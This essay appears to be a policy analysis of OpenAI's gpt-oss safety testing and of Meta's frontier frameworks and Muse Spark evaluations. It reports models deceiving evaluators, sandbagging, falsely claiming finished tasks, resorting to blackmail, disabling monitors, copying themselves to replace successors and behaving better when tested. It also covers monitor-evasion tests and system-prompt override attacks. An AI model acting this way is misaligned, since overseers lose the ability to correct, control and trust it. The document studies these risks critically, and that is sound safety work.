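The limit this testing sets will not last, though. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used simple tools and fairly small datasets, and that more elaborate software, in which a model delegates work to copies of itself, has improved results in other studies. Since most of the cyber failures were failures of general competence as an agent, better software of this kind could reduce them, and OpenAI cannot withdraw gpt-oss if that happens.

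The experiment also suggests that one safeguard had little effect. OpenAI had cut the biology-related material in some of gpt-oss's training data by about half. To see whether this mattered, the team removed the refusals from o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not reduced in this way, and compared the two. They performed about equally well on biology. The comparison does not show whether removing all of the material would have had more effect.

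### Why self-improvement was left out, and how OpenAI decided

OpenAI did not fine-tune the model for self-improvement, the remaining tracked category. Wallace and colleagues explain that gpt-oss was not close to High in that category and that a little more training was unlikely to improve the necessary skills much. The ordinary version's scores support this explanation. For example, the gpt-oss models scored two percentage points below o4-mini on a test of whether a model can reproduce code changes made by OpenAI's engineers, and the best models across all the self-improvement tests were o3 and o4-mini.

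Leaving out self-improvement was reasonable, but it limits what the paper can show about loss of control. Of the tracked categories, OpenAI links self-improvement most directly to human control of AI, because very rapid progress could outpace oversight. OpenAI fine-tuned only for biology and hacking, the two categories in which the usual danger is a person with bad intentions.

OpenAI first confirmed that the ordinary gpt-oss-120b was below High in all three categories. It then asked two further questions:

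1. Could an attacker fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity?
2. Would the release significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models in general?

OpenAI answered no to both questions. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders who oversee the framework, reviewed the results on whether an attacker could reach High and agreed that the fine-tuned model had not. The group only makes recommendations. Under the framework, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision and may do so without the group's participation, and the board of directors can reverse it.

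OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with one other open model, DeepSeek R1-0528. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran its own tests for OpenAI and found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than that model. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 then came out, and OpenAI's follow-up tests showed that they were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. OpenAI had not fine-tuned any of the competitors to be dangerous, so it probably erred on the side of caution by underestimating how dangerous they could be and overestimating how much danger gpt-oss would add.

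This is a marginal-risk argument, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge its weakness. If every developer releases a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, models can eventually reach High without any single release looking significant. Wallace and colleagues therefore want developers to consider absolute risk as well, which OpenAI did by asking whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss to High.

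Answering these two questions would not have revealed a hidden goal in the model. If gpt-oss had learned to plant a security hole in one of every thousand programs, it could still have failed every biology test and every simulated attack, and it would have been no more dangerous than Kimi K2 when used by an attacker. OpenAI would have answered no to both questions and released it.

### METR's review of the method

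OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* describes the method as reviewed by external experts and as a step towards new safety standards for open-weight models. METR's own account shows that the review was much narrower than an assessment of the release.

OpenAI accepted recommendations only if they would improve the fine-tuning or the tests, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR received an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from an earlier trial of the method on o4-mini. It then met OpenAI's researchers to ask questions. METR states that it did not attempt a general assessment of gpt-oss's capabilities or "evaluate the merits of releasing its weights".

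The review was useful within those limits. METR made 17 recommendations, of which it considered six highly urgent. One was to train the model on biology data more like ProtocolQA, which OpenAI did by adding the procedures with deliberate errors. Another was to check ProtocolQA itself. OpenAI found that an earlier version had overestimated the models' performance, so it reran all the models on a corrected version. METR reports that OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, although METR's own table adds up to eight. Across all the reviewers, OpenAI says it acted on 11 of 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as highly urgent.

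The urgent recommendation that METR considers only partly addressed was to publish clear criteria for High capability. The criteria matter because o3 had already outscored the experts on three of the four biology tests then in use, all except ProtocolQA. METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold, so finding gpt-oss slightly weaker than o3 leaves a smaller margin than it might seem to. OpenAI first answered that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not reveal what they were, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Outsiders can read most of the scores, but without the thresholds they cannot check whether the model stayed below them.

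METR also mentions that a biotechnology company might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate work and then publish the new weights, which other people could develop further. Nobody in this example intends harm, and the company might have far more resources than the attacker OpenAI had in mind. OpenAI's scope for the review excluded what such a company might accidentally create.

The terms of the review also limited what METR could publish, because it had signed a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for its account. OpenAI asked it to remove a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft, saying that drafts are confidential. METR says it did not change its conclusions.

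### What the card reports about the models' own behaviour

The model card does contain some tests of how the released models behave, the most relevant of which concern what OpenAI calls the instruction hierarchy. A company that builds a product on gpt-oss can give it standing instructions in a system message or a developer message, and the model should follow these even if a user asks for something else. OpenAI tested this with conflicting instructions. For example, the system message forbade the model to say "access granted" while a user tried to trick it into saying it. The table gives some of the results, along with how often the models answered factual questions wrongly.

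| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the system message secret from a user | 83.2% | 88.1% | 99.3% |
| Resists a user who tries to override the system message | 78.0% | 63.9% | 91.7% |
| Withholds a phrase that the developer message forbids | 90.9% | 66.1% | 91.2% |
| Withholds a password that the developer message protects | 100% | 94.6% | 94.7% |
| Wrong answers to general factual questions (SimpleQA) | 78.2% | 91.4% | 75.0% |
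| Wrong answers to questions about people (PersonQA) | 49.1% | 53.2% | 36.1% |

Users overrode the system message in 22% of the attempts with gpt-oss-120b and 36% with gpt-oss-20b, compared with about 8% for o4-mini. OpenAI says it does not know why the open models did worse and that more research is needed. It adds that the open models resist known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) about as well as o4-mini, and that developers who need more protection can fine-tune them.

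These tests mainly measure resistance to attacks, since in each one a user tries to make the model misbehave. A low score means that someone can talk the model out of its instructions, not that it has aims of its own. The result also matters for controlling a misaligned model. A company that runs gpt-oss as an agent might write in the system message that the model must ask a person before deleting files. If the model does not reliably give such instructions priority, the company loses one of its few ways of supervising it. Anyone who downloads gpt-oss has to build the other protections that OpenAI provides for its hosted models.

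The factual questions reveal something closer to a propensity. OpenAI explains the high error rates by saying that smaller models know less, and notes that both tests were run without browsing, which usually helps. But a model that doesn't know an answer can also say so. On PersonQA, gpt-oss-120b answered 29.8% of the questions correctly and 49.1% wrongly, and presumably declined to answer the other 21.1%. Of the questions it did not get right, it therefore guessed wrongly on

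49.1 ÷ (100 − 29.8) = 70%,

while the figure for o4-mini was 56%. Lack of knowledge does not explain this difference, because the calculation leaves out the questions that each model answered correctly. On SimpleQA the difference goes slightly the other way, at 94% for gpt-oss-120b and 98% for o4-mini, so the evidence does not show that gpt-oss is generally more inclined to guess. It does show that a card can report how a model behaves when it lacks an answer, and that the total error rate mixes this up with how much the model knows.

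OpenAI set no threshold for any of these results. It found that the open models were worse than o4-mini at following the instruction hierarchy, could not explain why, and released them with a note about what developers could do. That may well have been the right decision, given how mild the problem was, but it leaves the card without an example of a behavioural result that would have stopped the release.

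### A way to detect deception, but no measurement of it

OpenAI's most deliberate precaution against misaligned behaviour, described in its launch post, was to leave the chain of thought untrained. According to the model card, it did this because its earlier research had found that a model could learn to hide its thinking and keep misbehaving if training penalised "bad thoughts". As a result, the reasoning may include invented facts or language that breaks OpenAI's usual policies, and the company advises developers not to show it to users unfiltered.

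This decision helps others look for deception, and OpenAI could have used the same method before release. It could have given the models several thousand ordinary tasks, had a monitor read their reasoning, and published how often the reasoning suggested that a model was misleading the user or had recognised a test. The card contains no such figure and reports no tests of deception, scheming, sabotage or sandbagging, although OpenAI's own list of research categories included sandbagging and undermining safeguards.

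OpenAI had methods for measuring deception at the time. Two days later it released GPT-5, a hosted model, with a system card that included a section on deception. OpenAI used a monitor to read the model's chain of thought in conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, and the monitor flagged about 2.1% of GPT-5's reasoning responses as deceptive, compared with 4.8% for o3. OpenAI also gave GPT-5 tasks it could not complete, for example because a tool was broken, to see whether it would admit this. METR wrote a report on GPT-5 as well, and that one evaluated the model itself.

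OpenAI could still correct GPT-5 after release but not the gpt-oss models, yet it published a deception rate only for GPT-5. GPT-5 was more capable, and OpenAI treated it as High in biology, so the company's framework required more. OpenAI also expected far more people to use GPT-5. These are reasons to treat the two releases differently, but they don't explain the missing figure, since OpenAI could have run the same monitor on gpt-oss's answers to the same kinds of prompts.

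For gpt-oss, OpenAI left much of this search to the public. When it released the models, it opened a red-teaming contest on gpt-oss-20b, hosted by the data-science site Kaggle, with $500,000 in prizes. Entrants could report up to five problems that nobody had found before, with the evidence needed to reproduce them. The suggested topics included deception, sabotage, sandbagging and evaluation awareness, and covered most of what was missing from the model card. OpenAI said it would publish a report and a set of tests based on the findings that its judges confirmed.

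A contest like this attracts people with many different ideas about what might go wrong, and they can inspect the model's weights as well as its answers. But prizes reward people for finding failures, so the winning entries cannot show how often those failures happen. The contest also used only the smaller model, so its findings may not apply to gpt-oss-120b, the model OpenAI fine-tuned for the misuse tests.

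The timing is the more serious limitation, because no entry could influence the decision to release. If someone had found a dangerous tendency in the second week, OpenAI could have warned users and trained a better model, but it could not have taken back the weights people had already downloaded. OpenAI could have held a smaller contest before release by giving selected entrants access through its API. They could not have inspected the weights, but they could have looked for deception and sabotage while OpenAI could still act on what they found.

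In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models fine-tuned from gpt-oss to classify content according to a policy that the user supplies. Because OpenAI had added no new biological or cybersecurity data, it concluded that its worst-case estimates from testing gpt-oss also applied to the new models. That is a sensible inference about dangerous skills, which a model is unlikely to gain from learning to classify content. It would not work for misalignment, because fine-tuning on harmless data can change how a model behaves, and a developer would have to test the new model to find out whether it had.

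## Loss-of-control thresholds: Meta's framework of 2025 and its revision of 2026

Meta's first safety framework, from February 2025, covered only harm that people might use a model to cause. In its April 2026 revision, Meta added loss of control as a risk domain alongside weapons and hacking, and suggested passing scores for two tests of a model's tendencies. The revised framework applies to both open-weight and hosted models. OpenAI's framework, by comparison, does not include a model's own conduct among the categories it tracks.

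### The 2025 framework and its human attackers

Meta (2025) published the *Frontier AI Framework* on 3 February, after signing international safety commitments the previous May. The framework covered two domains: cybersecurity, and chemical and biological risks. Meta named three catastrophic outcomes in each, such as an automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network, or the spread of known biological weapons to people with little skill. Each outcome had to be plausible, catastrophic, impossible with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

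Meta then wrote threat scenarios, which describe how someone might use a model to bring an outcome about, and sorted models into three levels:

- Critical, if the model would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk. The measure was to stop development.
- High, if the model gave significant help towards a scenario without enabling all of it. The measure was "do not release".
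- Moderate, if the model gave no significant help. Meta could release it.

Meta considered a model uniquely enabling if the scenario would not occur without it. Read literally, this definition excludes a dangerous model whenever an equally dangerous one is already available. The line between High and Critical was also hard to draw. Meta judged whether an outcome was new partly by its cost, so any model that made an attack cheaper than before could count as enabling a new outcome.

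Every scenario in Meta's 2025 framework began with a person or group that wanted to do harm. The framework mentioned deception by the model only as something that might make test results unreliable. Its "uniquely enable" standard would have suited misalignment fairly well, since a model that plants security holes unasked is the essential factor in the damage, but Meta had no such scenario to apply it to.

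Meta used the same three levels for open and closed models. It said it intended "to continue to openly release models to the ecosystem" and argued that publishing weights lets outsiders assess a model independently. It also promised to design its tests around the planned form of release and listed staged release among its possible mitigations.

In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, welcomed Meta's admission that some models might be too dangerous to release. It objected that the framework dealt only with misuse when experts expected AI agents to become a major trend. It found the word "uniquely" ambiguous because it was unclear whether a model would still count if another model, or a small group of human experts, could do the same. It also complained that a model counted only if it had all the capabilities a threat requires, so one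 that helped with a single important step might be missed. The High level partly addresses this complaint, but Meta's first round of tests did look for all the required capabilities before going further. The group also pointed out that no American law made Meta keep its promises, and called for binding independent evaluations.

### An open release under the 2025 rules, and what MASK measures

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) applies the 2025 framework to an open-weight release. Code World Model (CWM) has 32 billion weights and is designed to write and reason about code. Meta compared it with three open models: gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and its own Llama 4 Maverick. CWM did roughly as well as the others or worse on hacking and biology, and none of the four took over any of ten practice machines. Meta concluded that CWM added no risk beyond what already existed,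 rated its risk moderate and published the weights.

This was more thorough than Meta's assessment of Llama 3, which, according to Wallace and colleagues, relied on refusal rates. But Meta did not try malicious fine-tuning on CWM, because it assumed a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption is weak for open weights, since one expert can retrain the model and share the result with everyone else. Meta said it intended to explore fine-tuning in future evaluations.

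The report also has a chapter on propensities, which the 2025 framework did not require. The chapter's one published result comes from MASK, a benchmark of 1,000 scenarios that measures whether a model will contradict what it knows when its instructions push it to. For example, a scenario might tell a company's assistant to deny a product fault that the model knows about. Testers compare the model's answer under pressure with what they can establish about its knowledge. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts that knowledge, but not if the model is simply mistaken. Answers that agree with the knowledge count as honest, as do refusals and evasions.

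Meta reports two scores:

honesty = 1 − (lies ÷ all scenarios)

normalised honesty = 1 − (lies ÷ scenarios in which testers could establish what the model knows)

CWM scored 52.6% on the first measure and 44.8% on the second, so testers must have established its knowledge in about 86% of the scenarios (47.4 ÷ 55.2). Meta prefers the second score, which is normalised and more conservative.

| Model | Normalised honesty on MASK |
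|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 87.3% |
| CWM, judged on its reasoning and answer | 55.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 48.4% |
| CWM, judged on its answer alone | 44.8% |

CWM often stated the truth in its reasoning and then gave a false answer, so it was rated more honest when the judge could read the reasoning. Meta also tried a system prompt that instructed the model to state what it knew and think through any conflict with its instructions. The prompt raised the honesty score from 44.8% to 56.8% when the judge saw only the answers, but Meta did not know whether it made the model worse at other tasks.

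MASK does test propensity, and Meta published the result. But the pressure to lie comes from the model's instructions, so a low score mostly means that the model follows instructions at the expense of honesty. A model with a hidden goal could score 100% if it lied only for its own reasons and none of them arose in the scenarios.

Meta ran tests closer to that problem, on whether CWM resists correction or seeks power. It said the results raised no concerns but the research was too immature to interpret meaningfully, and it did not publish the results. Readers therefore cannot check Meta's assurance about the tendencies that matter most for loss of control.

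### What the revision relaxed and what it added

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the earlier document on 7 April 2026. In its announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta called the new version "more rigorous". The framework's change log shows that some provisions became stricter and others less strict.

The 2026 revision made the measures more permissive. For a Critical model, "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations", and for a High model, "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations". Meta can now proceed at any level once it has implemented and validated safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate. The difference may be smaller in practice than it appears, because under the 2025 version Meta was also meant to reduce a High model's risk to moderate, and could presumably have released the model afterwards. But Meta gave up the clear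 default of pausing work on a Critical model first and looking for mitigations afterwards.

A model can now reach those levels more easily, because it needs only to "substantially contribute" to a scenario, which Meta defines as being a material factor in it. A model can be a material factor even if a rival would have served just as well, so the change deals with much of the Center for AI Policy's complaint about "uniquely". Meta also changed what counts as a new danger, though the change log doesn't mention this. In 2025 it asked whether an outcome was already possible with existing tools, and it now excludes general-purpose AI from those tools. Other companies' models therefore no longer raise the baseline, which should prevent the gradual drift towards danger that worried Wallace and colleagues.

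Besides loss of control, Meta added named decision-makers (its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk), protection for employees who report violations, and a promise to publish a preparedness report for every frontier release, open or closed. Meta must update the report if moving a model from closed deployment to open release materially changes the risk. It also promised a "model spec" (a description of how its models should behave) and results of tests against it. The behavior it describes is to include accepting shutdown and not seeking power by coercion. The spec helps testers find misalignment, because they can hardly measure a departure from what the developer intended until the developer has written it down.

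The 2026 revision omits the statement that Meta intends to keep releasing models openly. Meta still lists transparency as a benefit of sharing weights, but only where sharing them is consistent with the framework.

Meta applies the framework to a model if it was trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, is likely to be more capable in a risk domain than Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones, or is at least as advanced as a model Meta has already found dangerous without safeguards. A smaller open-weight model might meet none of these conditions, whatever its tendencies, and thousands of companies could still build on it.

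### Two kinds of control, and the tests for losing them

Meta uses "loss of control" in the usual sense, but only where people have no feasible way to regain control and the AI systems could have significant effects in the world. It looks for failures of the controls that exist today, because many of the ways a disaster could happen would require such a failure. It does not try to list the disasters that might follow, since many may be impossible to foresee.

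The framework covers two controls: the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment and the ability to monitor it in operation. The table shows how Meta thinks each might fail and how it tests for those failures. Meta runs the harder tests, which it calls enhanced evaluations, only on models that pass at least one of the simpler tests, which it calls capability checkpoints.

| Control that fails | How it might fail | Capability checkpoint | Enhanced evaluation |
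|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation before deployment | AI speeds up development until new abilities appear faster than Meta can test them | The model consistently completes software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more | It does the research of a senior engineer at Meta, or AI progress accelerates well beyond its historical rate |
| Evaluation before deployment | The model behaves differently in tests than in use | It changes its performance selectively in a test designed to bring this out | It recognises tests and consistently adapts to them without being caught |
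| Monitoring in operation | The model disables or evades its monitors | It can carry out a second, conflicting task alongside the one it was given | It can do so while avoiding detection |

None of these failures requires a human attacker. The capabilities Meta considers relevant include a model's ability to recognise that its goal may differ from its evaluators'. The 2026 revision therefore clearly treats misalignment as a separate risk from misuse, which the 2025 framework did not do.

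In the enhanced evaluations, Meta also sensibly treats a model as able to evade detection if the company "cannot rule out" the ability with reasonable confidence. A model that can hide its behaviour from testers might hide that ability too, so a clean result is weak evidence. The checkpoints do not have this safeguard, so a model that deliberately did badly on these simpler tests might never reach the enhanced evaluations. However, it would also have to do badly at software engineering, an ability developers usually want to show off and measure in many other ways.

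Meta keeps two further failures on a research list because it thinks nobody can yet test for them rigorously. In the first, people gradually become so dependent on AI that they can no longer review or override it. In the second, a model escapes containment by copying its weights elsewhere or acquiring money and computing power.

### The pass marks for honesty and agentic misalignment

Meta adds propensity tests to the enhanced evaluations. Its illustrative limits are a score of at least 40% on MASK and at most 50% on a test of agentic misalignment, which gives a model working as an agent opportunities to act harmfully, for example to avoid being replaced. The limits apply once a model can usually complete two-hour software tasks, or can carry out a malicious task alongside a legitimate one in a way that nobody would notice without a monitor.

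Publishing numerical limits lets outsiders criticise them, and Meta's are lenient. All four models in the CWM comparison would pass the MASK limit, including CWM judged on its answers alone. Meta does not explain why it chose 40% and 50%, or say whether the MASK limit refers to the normalised score. CWM's result varies by up to 18 percentage points depending on which score is used and whether its reasoning is counted. Muse Spark, the hosted model to which Meta first applied the new rules, narrowly passed the agentic misalignment limit with a score of 47.7%, according to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*.

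Failing a limit also doesn't automatically block a release. Meta includes the limits in its criteria for accepting risk, but says that they may change and that it considers the results alongside capability tests and other factors in a "holistic assessment".

### Two invented models

Suppose Meta is considering publishing the weights of a model called Alder. Alder completes 25% of two-hour software tasks. It does not selectively change its performance in tests, and it fails when it has to pursue two conflicting tasks. It scores 30% on MASK and 70% on agentic misalignment, well outside both limits.

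Alder has not reached any checkpoint, so the limits do not apply. Meta rates it "moderate or lower" for loss of control and requires no specific mitigations. If its biology and cybersecurity results are also moderate, the framework permits Meta to publish the weights. Meta may report the poor scores or hold Alder back for reasons outside the framework, but the framework does not require either.

The argument for this result is that a model that fails three-quarters of two-hour tasks is unlikely to outrun Meta's researchers or defeat its monitors, and that Alder's lies would cause smaller harms than the catastrophes the framework concerns. But Alder's success rate may not stay at 25%. Suppose other people give it better tools and a little more training, and it now completes 60% of the tasks. If Meta had measured 60% before release, the limits would have applied and Alder would have failed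 both, even though its tendencies could be exactly the same as before.

Birch is more capable and completes 80% of two-hour tasks, so it goes on to the enhanced evaluations. Suppose these show that it cannot do a senior engineer's research and cannot reliably deceive testers or monitors. It scores 41% on MASK and 49% on agentic misalignment, one point inside each limit. Meta can rate Birch moderate as well and publish its weights.

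If testers could establish Birch's knowledge in 860 of the 1,000 MASK scenarios, a normalised score of 41% means that it lied in about 507 of them. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.41 × 0.59 ÷ 860) = 0.033,

or 3.3 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 38% to 44%. If the agentic misalignment result comes from 100 independent trials, its margin is almost 10 points, and the true rate could be as high as 59%. The framework contains no rule for a result whose margin of error crosses the limit. Meta could require the whole margin to fall on the safe side, in which case Birch would fail both tests.

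Publishing the weights also lets users change or remove the system prompt, which Meta controls when it hosts a model. Suppose Birch scored 41% with a system prompt that encourages honesty, and that the prompt raised its score by 12 points, as a similar one did for CWM. Without the prompt, Birch would score 29%. For an open release, the relevant score is the lowest that ordinary users are likely to produce, and Meta has not said that it would use that score.

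### Where the rules are stricter for open weights

Meta says the same standards apply to open, API and closed deployments, but some of its tests depend on the form of release. It considers attackers who can only send prompts to a closed model, and for open weights it also considers attackers who can change the model's behaviour through further training. Before publishing weights, Meta will train the model on the relevant domain to estimate the upper limit of what it could do, which corrects the main weakness of the CWM assessment.

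In cybersecurity, for example, Meta starts with simple hacking challenges and gives the model ten attempts at each. A model that solves less than 75% of the challenges in every category does not exceed moderate risk. For open weights, Meta also runs these tests after fine-tuning, which makes it harder to stay under the limit. In biology, a model above moderate risk must, among other things, refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a set of dangerous questions, and at least 40% of the time under attack. Since attackers can train refusals out of published weights, a model that needs those refusals would have great difficulty qualifying for open release.

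The loss-of-control chapter contains no such adjustment. Meta explains that weapons and hacking risks are more likely to come from adversarial use, while loss of control "may occur with similar probability with any type of deployment", including use inside the company. This is a fair point about how the problem begins, since a model may evade its monitors on Meta's own servers, where it might also have access to more valuable systems. But, as with the similar argument from Tse and colleagues, the harm may not be equal even if the probability is, because Meta can switch off only its own copies.

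Meta's promise to train a model before publishing its weights could help, since Meta does not restrict it to biology and cybersecurity. If Meta trained Alder on software engineering before release, it might discover that the model could reach 60%, and the propensity limits would then apply. The loss-of-control chapter includes neither this training nor a test of whether good behaviour survives ordinary fine-tuning. Such a test would matter for Birch, because a small change could push it past either limit.

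### Which safeguards would still work on other people's servers

Meta lists four near-term mitigations for loss of control but does not say how publishing the weights would affect them. The assessment below is an inference from how each mitigation works.

Detection systems, used both before and during deployment, are first on the list. The ones Meta uses before release would work as well for an open model as for a closed one. Once Meta releases the weights, however, it cannot see what the model does, so detection depends on whoever runs it. Meta could publish its detectors with the weights. LlamaFirewall, its open-source system, would be suitable because it can inspect a model's reasoning for signs that an attacker has manipulated it. Hobbyists probably would not install such a system, though a bank might well do so.

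Meta also plans to develop safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. A safety case for a hosted model could rely on Meta's monitors and its ability to shut the model down. Meta would need a separate case for open weights that assumed neither, and that case would probably have to rely on what the model is unable or unwilling to do. Birch's narrow passes would be weak evidence for such a case.

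Research into keeping models monitorable would retain more of its value. If Meta trains a model so that its written reasoning accurately reflects what it is doing, everyone who downloads the weights gets a model with that property. However, further training by others could weaken it, and monitoring still requires someone to read the reasoning.

Finally, Meta wants to track how much autonomous research by AI speeds up progress. It can do this in its own laboratories, but it would not know how quickly another company was developing new models with the published weights, or whether that company tested them.

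Publishing the weights also changes the danger that a model will copy itself elsewhere, which is on Meta's research list. A hosted model would first have to get past the security around its weights, and Meta might detect the attempt. An agent running on published weights could download another copy from a public website. It would still need a computer to run the copy on, but Meta would have no break-in to detect.

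## From threshold to decision: Meta's Muse Spark and Muse Glimmer

Meta announced Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, the day after it published the revised framework. Muse Spark powers the company's assistant, Meta AI, and Meta kept the model's weights private. In August the company published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-weight model distilled from Muse Spark. Meta rated the loss-of-control risk of both models "moderate or lower". It based Muse Spark's rating on a long series of tests and inferred Muse Glimmer's rating from Muse Spark's.

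### The ratings and who approved them

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, covers the original model. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a hosted successor in which several agents work on one question, and Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) covers another, which outside developers can build on through an API. Meta gives Muse Glimmer's ratings in the model card it posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The table gives each model's ratings before safeguards.

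| Model | Form of release | Chemical and biological | Cybersecurity | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark (April) | Chat | High | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Spark Contemplating (June) | Chat | High | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (July) | Chat and API | High | High not ruled out | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Glimmer (August) | Open weights | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower (inferred) | Moderate or lower (inferred) |

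Muse Spark's High rating means Meta could not rule out that the model would contribute substantially to a chemical or biological attack. For example, the model did much better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. In response, Meta trained the model and its surrounding system to refuse dangerous questions, detected users who kept trying, and monitored long-term patterns of use. With safeguards in place, Meta rated the three hosted models moderate or lower in every domain.

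The two executives named as decision-makers in the framework decided Muse Spark's risk ratings in consultation with the company's legal, policy, risk and compliance teams. No outside body had a vote in the process Meta describes. Before the full launch, Meta gave early versions to a small percentage of users, with the chemical and biological safeguards active.

### What the loss-of-control tests found

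The table shows Muse Spark's main results beside the levels that would have concerned Meta, which the company treats only as reference points.

| Test | Muse Spark | Level of concern |
|---|---|---|
| Solves software tasks that take a professional over an hour | 42.9% | About 50% |
| Wins a medal in machine-learning competitions (MLE-bench) | 15.8% | 60% |
| Completes an assigned task and a hidden one, with no monitor (SHADE-Arena) | 36.2% | 60% |
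| Completes both while a monitor watches | 8.8% | 60% |
| Stays honest under pressure (MASK) | 89.1% | Below 40% |
| Takes harmful action as an agent (agentic misalignment) | 47.7% | Above 50% |

Muse Spark often did badly because it stopped too soon. It had 24 hours for each machine-learning competition but submitted its work after an average of about four. In SHADE-Arena, a set of 26 challenges, it frequently finished the hidden task and then abandoned the one it was supposed to be doing. The share of runs in which it completed both tasks undetected fell below 2% when the monitor could read the model's reasoning as well as its actions.

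It did better at one of four stealth challenges developed at Google DeepMind. Acting as an email assistant, it had to work out which messages someone was monitoring and leak confidential information through the others. It succeeded in 62% of attempts, compared with a human baseline of 25%. It scored below the human baseline on the other three.

The agentic misalignment result is the most worrying in the table. In each of 234 scenarios, the model manages email for an invented company and learns that the company will replace it, restrict it or abandon the goal it was given. It can then resort to blackmail, espionage or letting someone die. The scenarios offer no ethical way to preserve the goal, so a well-behaved model has to accept failure. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did so every time, while Muse Spark took the harmful option in nearly half.

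Muse Spark's score is just inside the 50% limit, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 42.8% to 52.5%. Muse Spark, the first real model that Meta assessed under the new framework, therefore raised the same difficulty as the invented model Birch, described earlier. The limit may not have formally applied, since Muse Spark seems to have fallen short of the abilities that trigger it.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and scheming, ran further tests for Meta. When Apollo gave Muse Spark a goal without pressing it to succeed at all costs, the model acted covertly in 8% of cases on average. The rate rose to 30% on impossible coding tasks, where the model falsely claimed to have finished.

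Apollo then gave the model strong incentives to pursue a goal that conflicted with its developers' wishes. Muse Spark tried to disable its monitoring at what Meta calls significant rates. In another scenario, it often copied itself to a new server and replaced the model meant to succeed it. Meta gives these results little weight because the scenarios were simple and artificial and lacked realistic security. These limitations are a good reason to doubt that Muse Spark could escape from Meta's servers, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would try such things when someone gives it a goal and tells it to let nothing stand in the way.

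### The highest evaluation awareness Apollo had seen

Apollo also found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had examined. The model frequently called scenarios "alignment tests", named Apollo and similar organisations, and reasoned that it should behave well because someone was evaluating it. Apollo warned that this made its results on the model's tendencies hard to interpret, since the model might have behaved well either because it was aligned or because it was trying to pass.

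Meta compared runs in which Muse Spark's reasoning mentioned a possible test with runs in which it did not. It reports a significant difference in three of 20 evaluations and concludes that awareness of being tested had a limited effect. But by Meta's own count, it compared behaviour in only ten evaluations. The 20 include evaluations in which the model showed no awareness, and those could not have revealed an effect.

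Even "three of ten" is too reassuring, because some of the comparisons had almost no data. In two of them, Muse Spark mentioned a test in only three runs. Only five evaluations had at least 100 runs with such a remark, and three of those five showed a significant difference. The other two measured deception, which was so rare in both groups (1–2%) that there was little room for a difference.

Muse Spark behaved better in all three cases when it suspected a test:

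- It correctly declined to answer unanswerable questions 82% of the time, compared with 57% otherwise.
- It invented details of missing images 14% of the time, compared with 32%.
- It scored 87% instead of 82% on following instructions in the right order of priority.

Meta rightly cautions that this does not prove causation. Some questions may be both easier and more obviously tests. The comparison could also understate the effect, because a model that recognises a test without saying so is put in the wrong group. Meta's published comparison omits MASK and agentic misalignment, the two tests of tendencies that Meta uses to assess loss of control.

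Meta did report on awareness in the agentic misalignment test when it assessed Muse Spark 1.1. That model took harmful action in only 1.1% of runs, but it voiced suspicion of a test in about 79% of them, and its behaviour differed significantly between the two groups. Meta says it acted harmfully in about 4% of the runs where it was aware. This cannot be right if all the figures describe the same runs, because 4% of 79% is 3.2%, which is already more than the total. The 4% probably belongs to the runs without a remark. In that case, the rate among the aware runs was

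(1.1 − 0.21 × 4) ÷ 0.79 = 0.3%,

and Muse Spark 1.1 acted harmfully about twelve times as often when it gave no sign of recognising the test. Even 4% would be a great improvement on Muse Spark's 47.7%. But for someone who wants to know how the model behaves in real work, 4% would be a better guide than 1.1%.

One possible remedy is to use tests that models cannot have read about. Muse Spark identified a possible test in about 18% of runs on public benchmarks but only 1% on Meta's private evaluations. Meta suggests that the model may have learned about the public benchmarks during training, or that the private scenarios may have seemed more realistic.

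### Why Meta still rated the risk moderate

Meta based its conclusion mainly on the limits of Muse Spark's capabilities. Meta accepts that it cannot reliably tell whether a model has harmful goals, so for the monitoring tests it assumed that Muse Spark did and checked whether the model could pursue them unnoticed. This is a sensible way to deal with Apollo's finding, because a model that cannot hide a second task from a simple monitor, even when testers instruct it to, will struggle to evade Meta's monitors whatever its goals.

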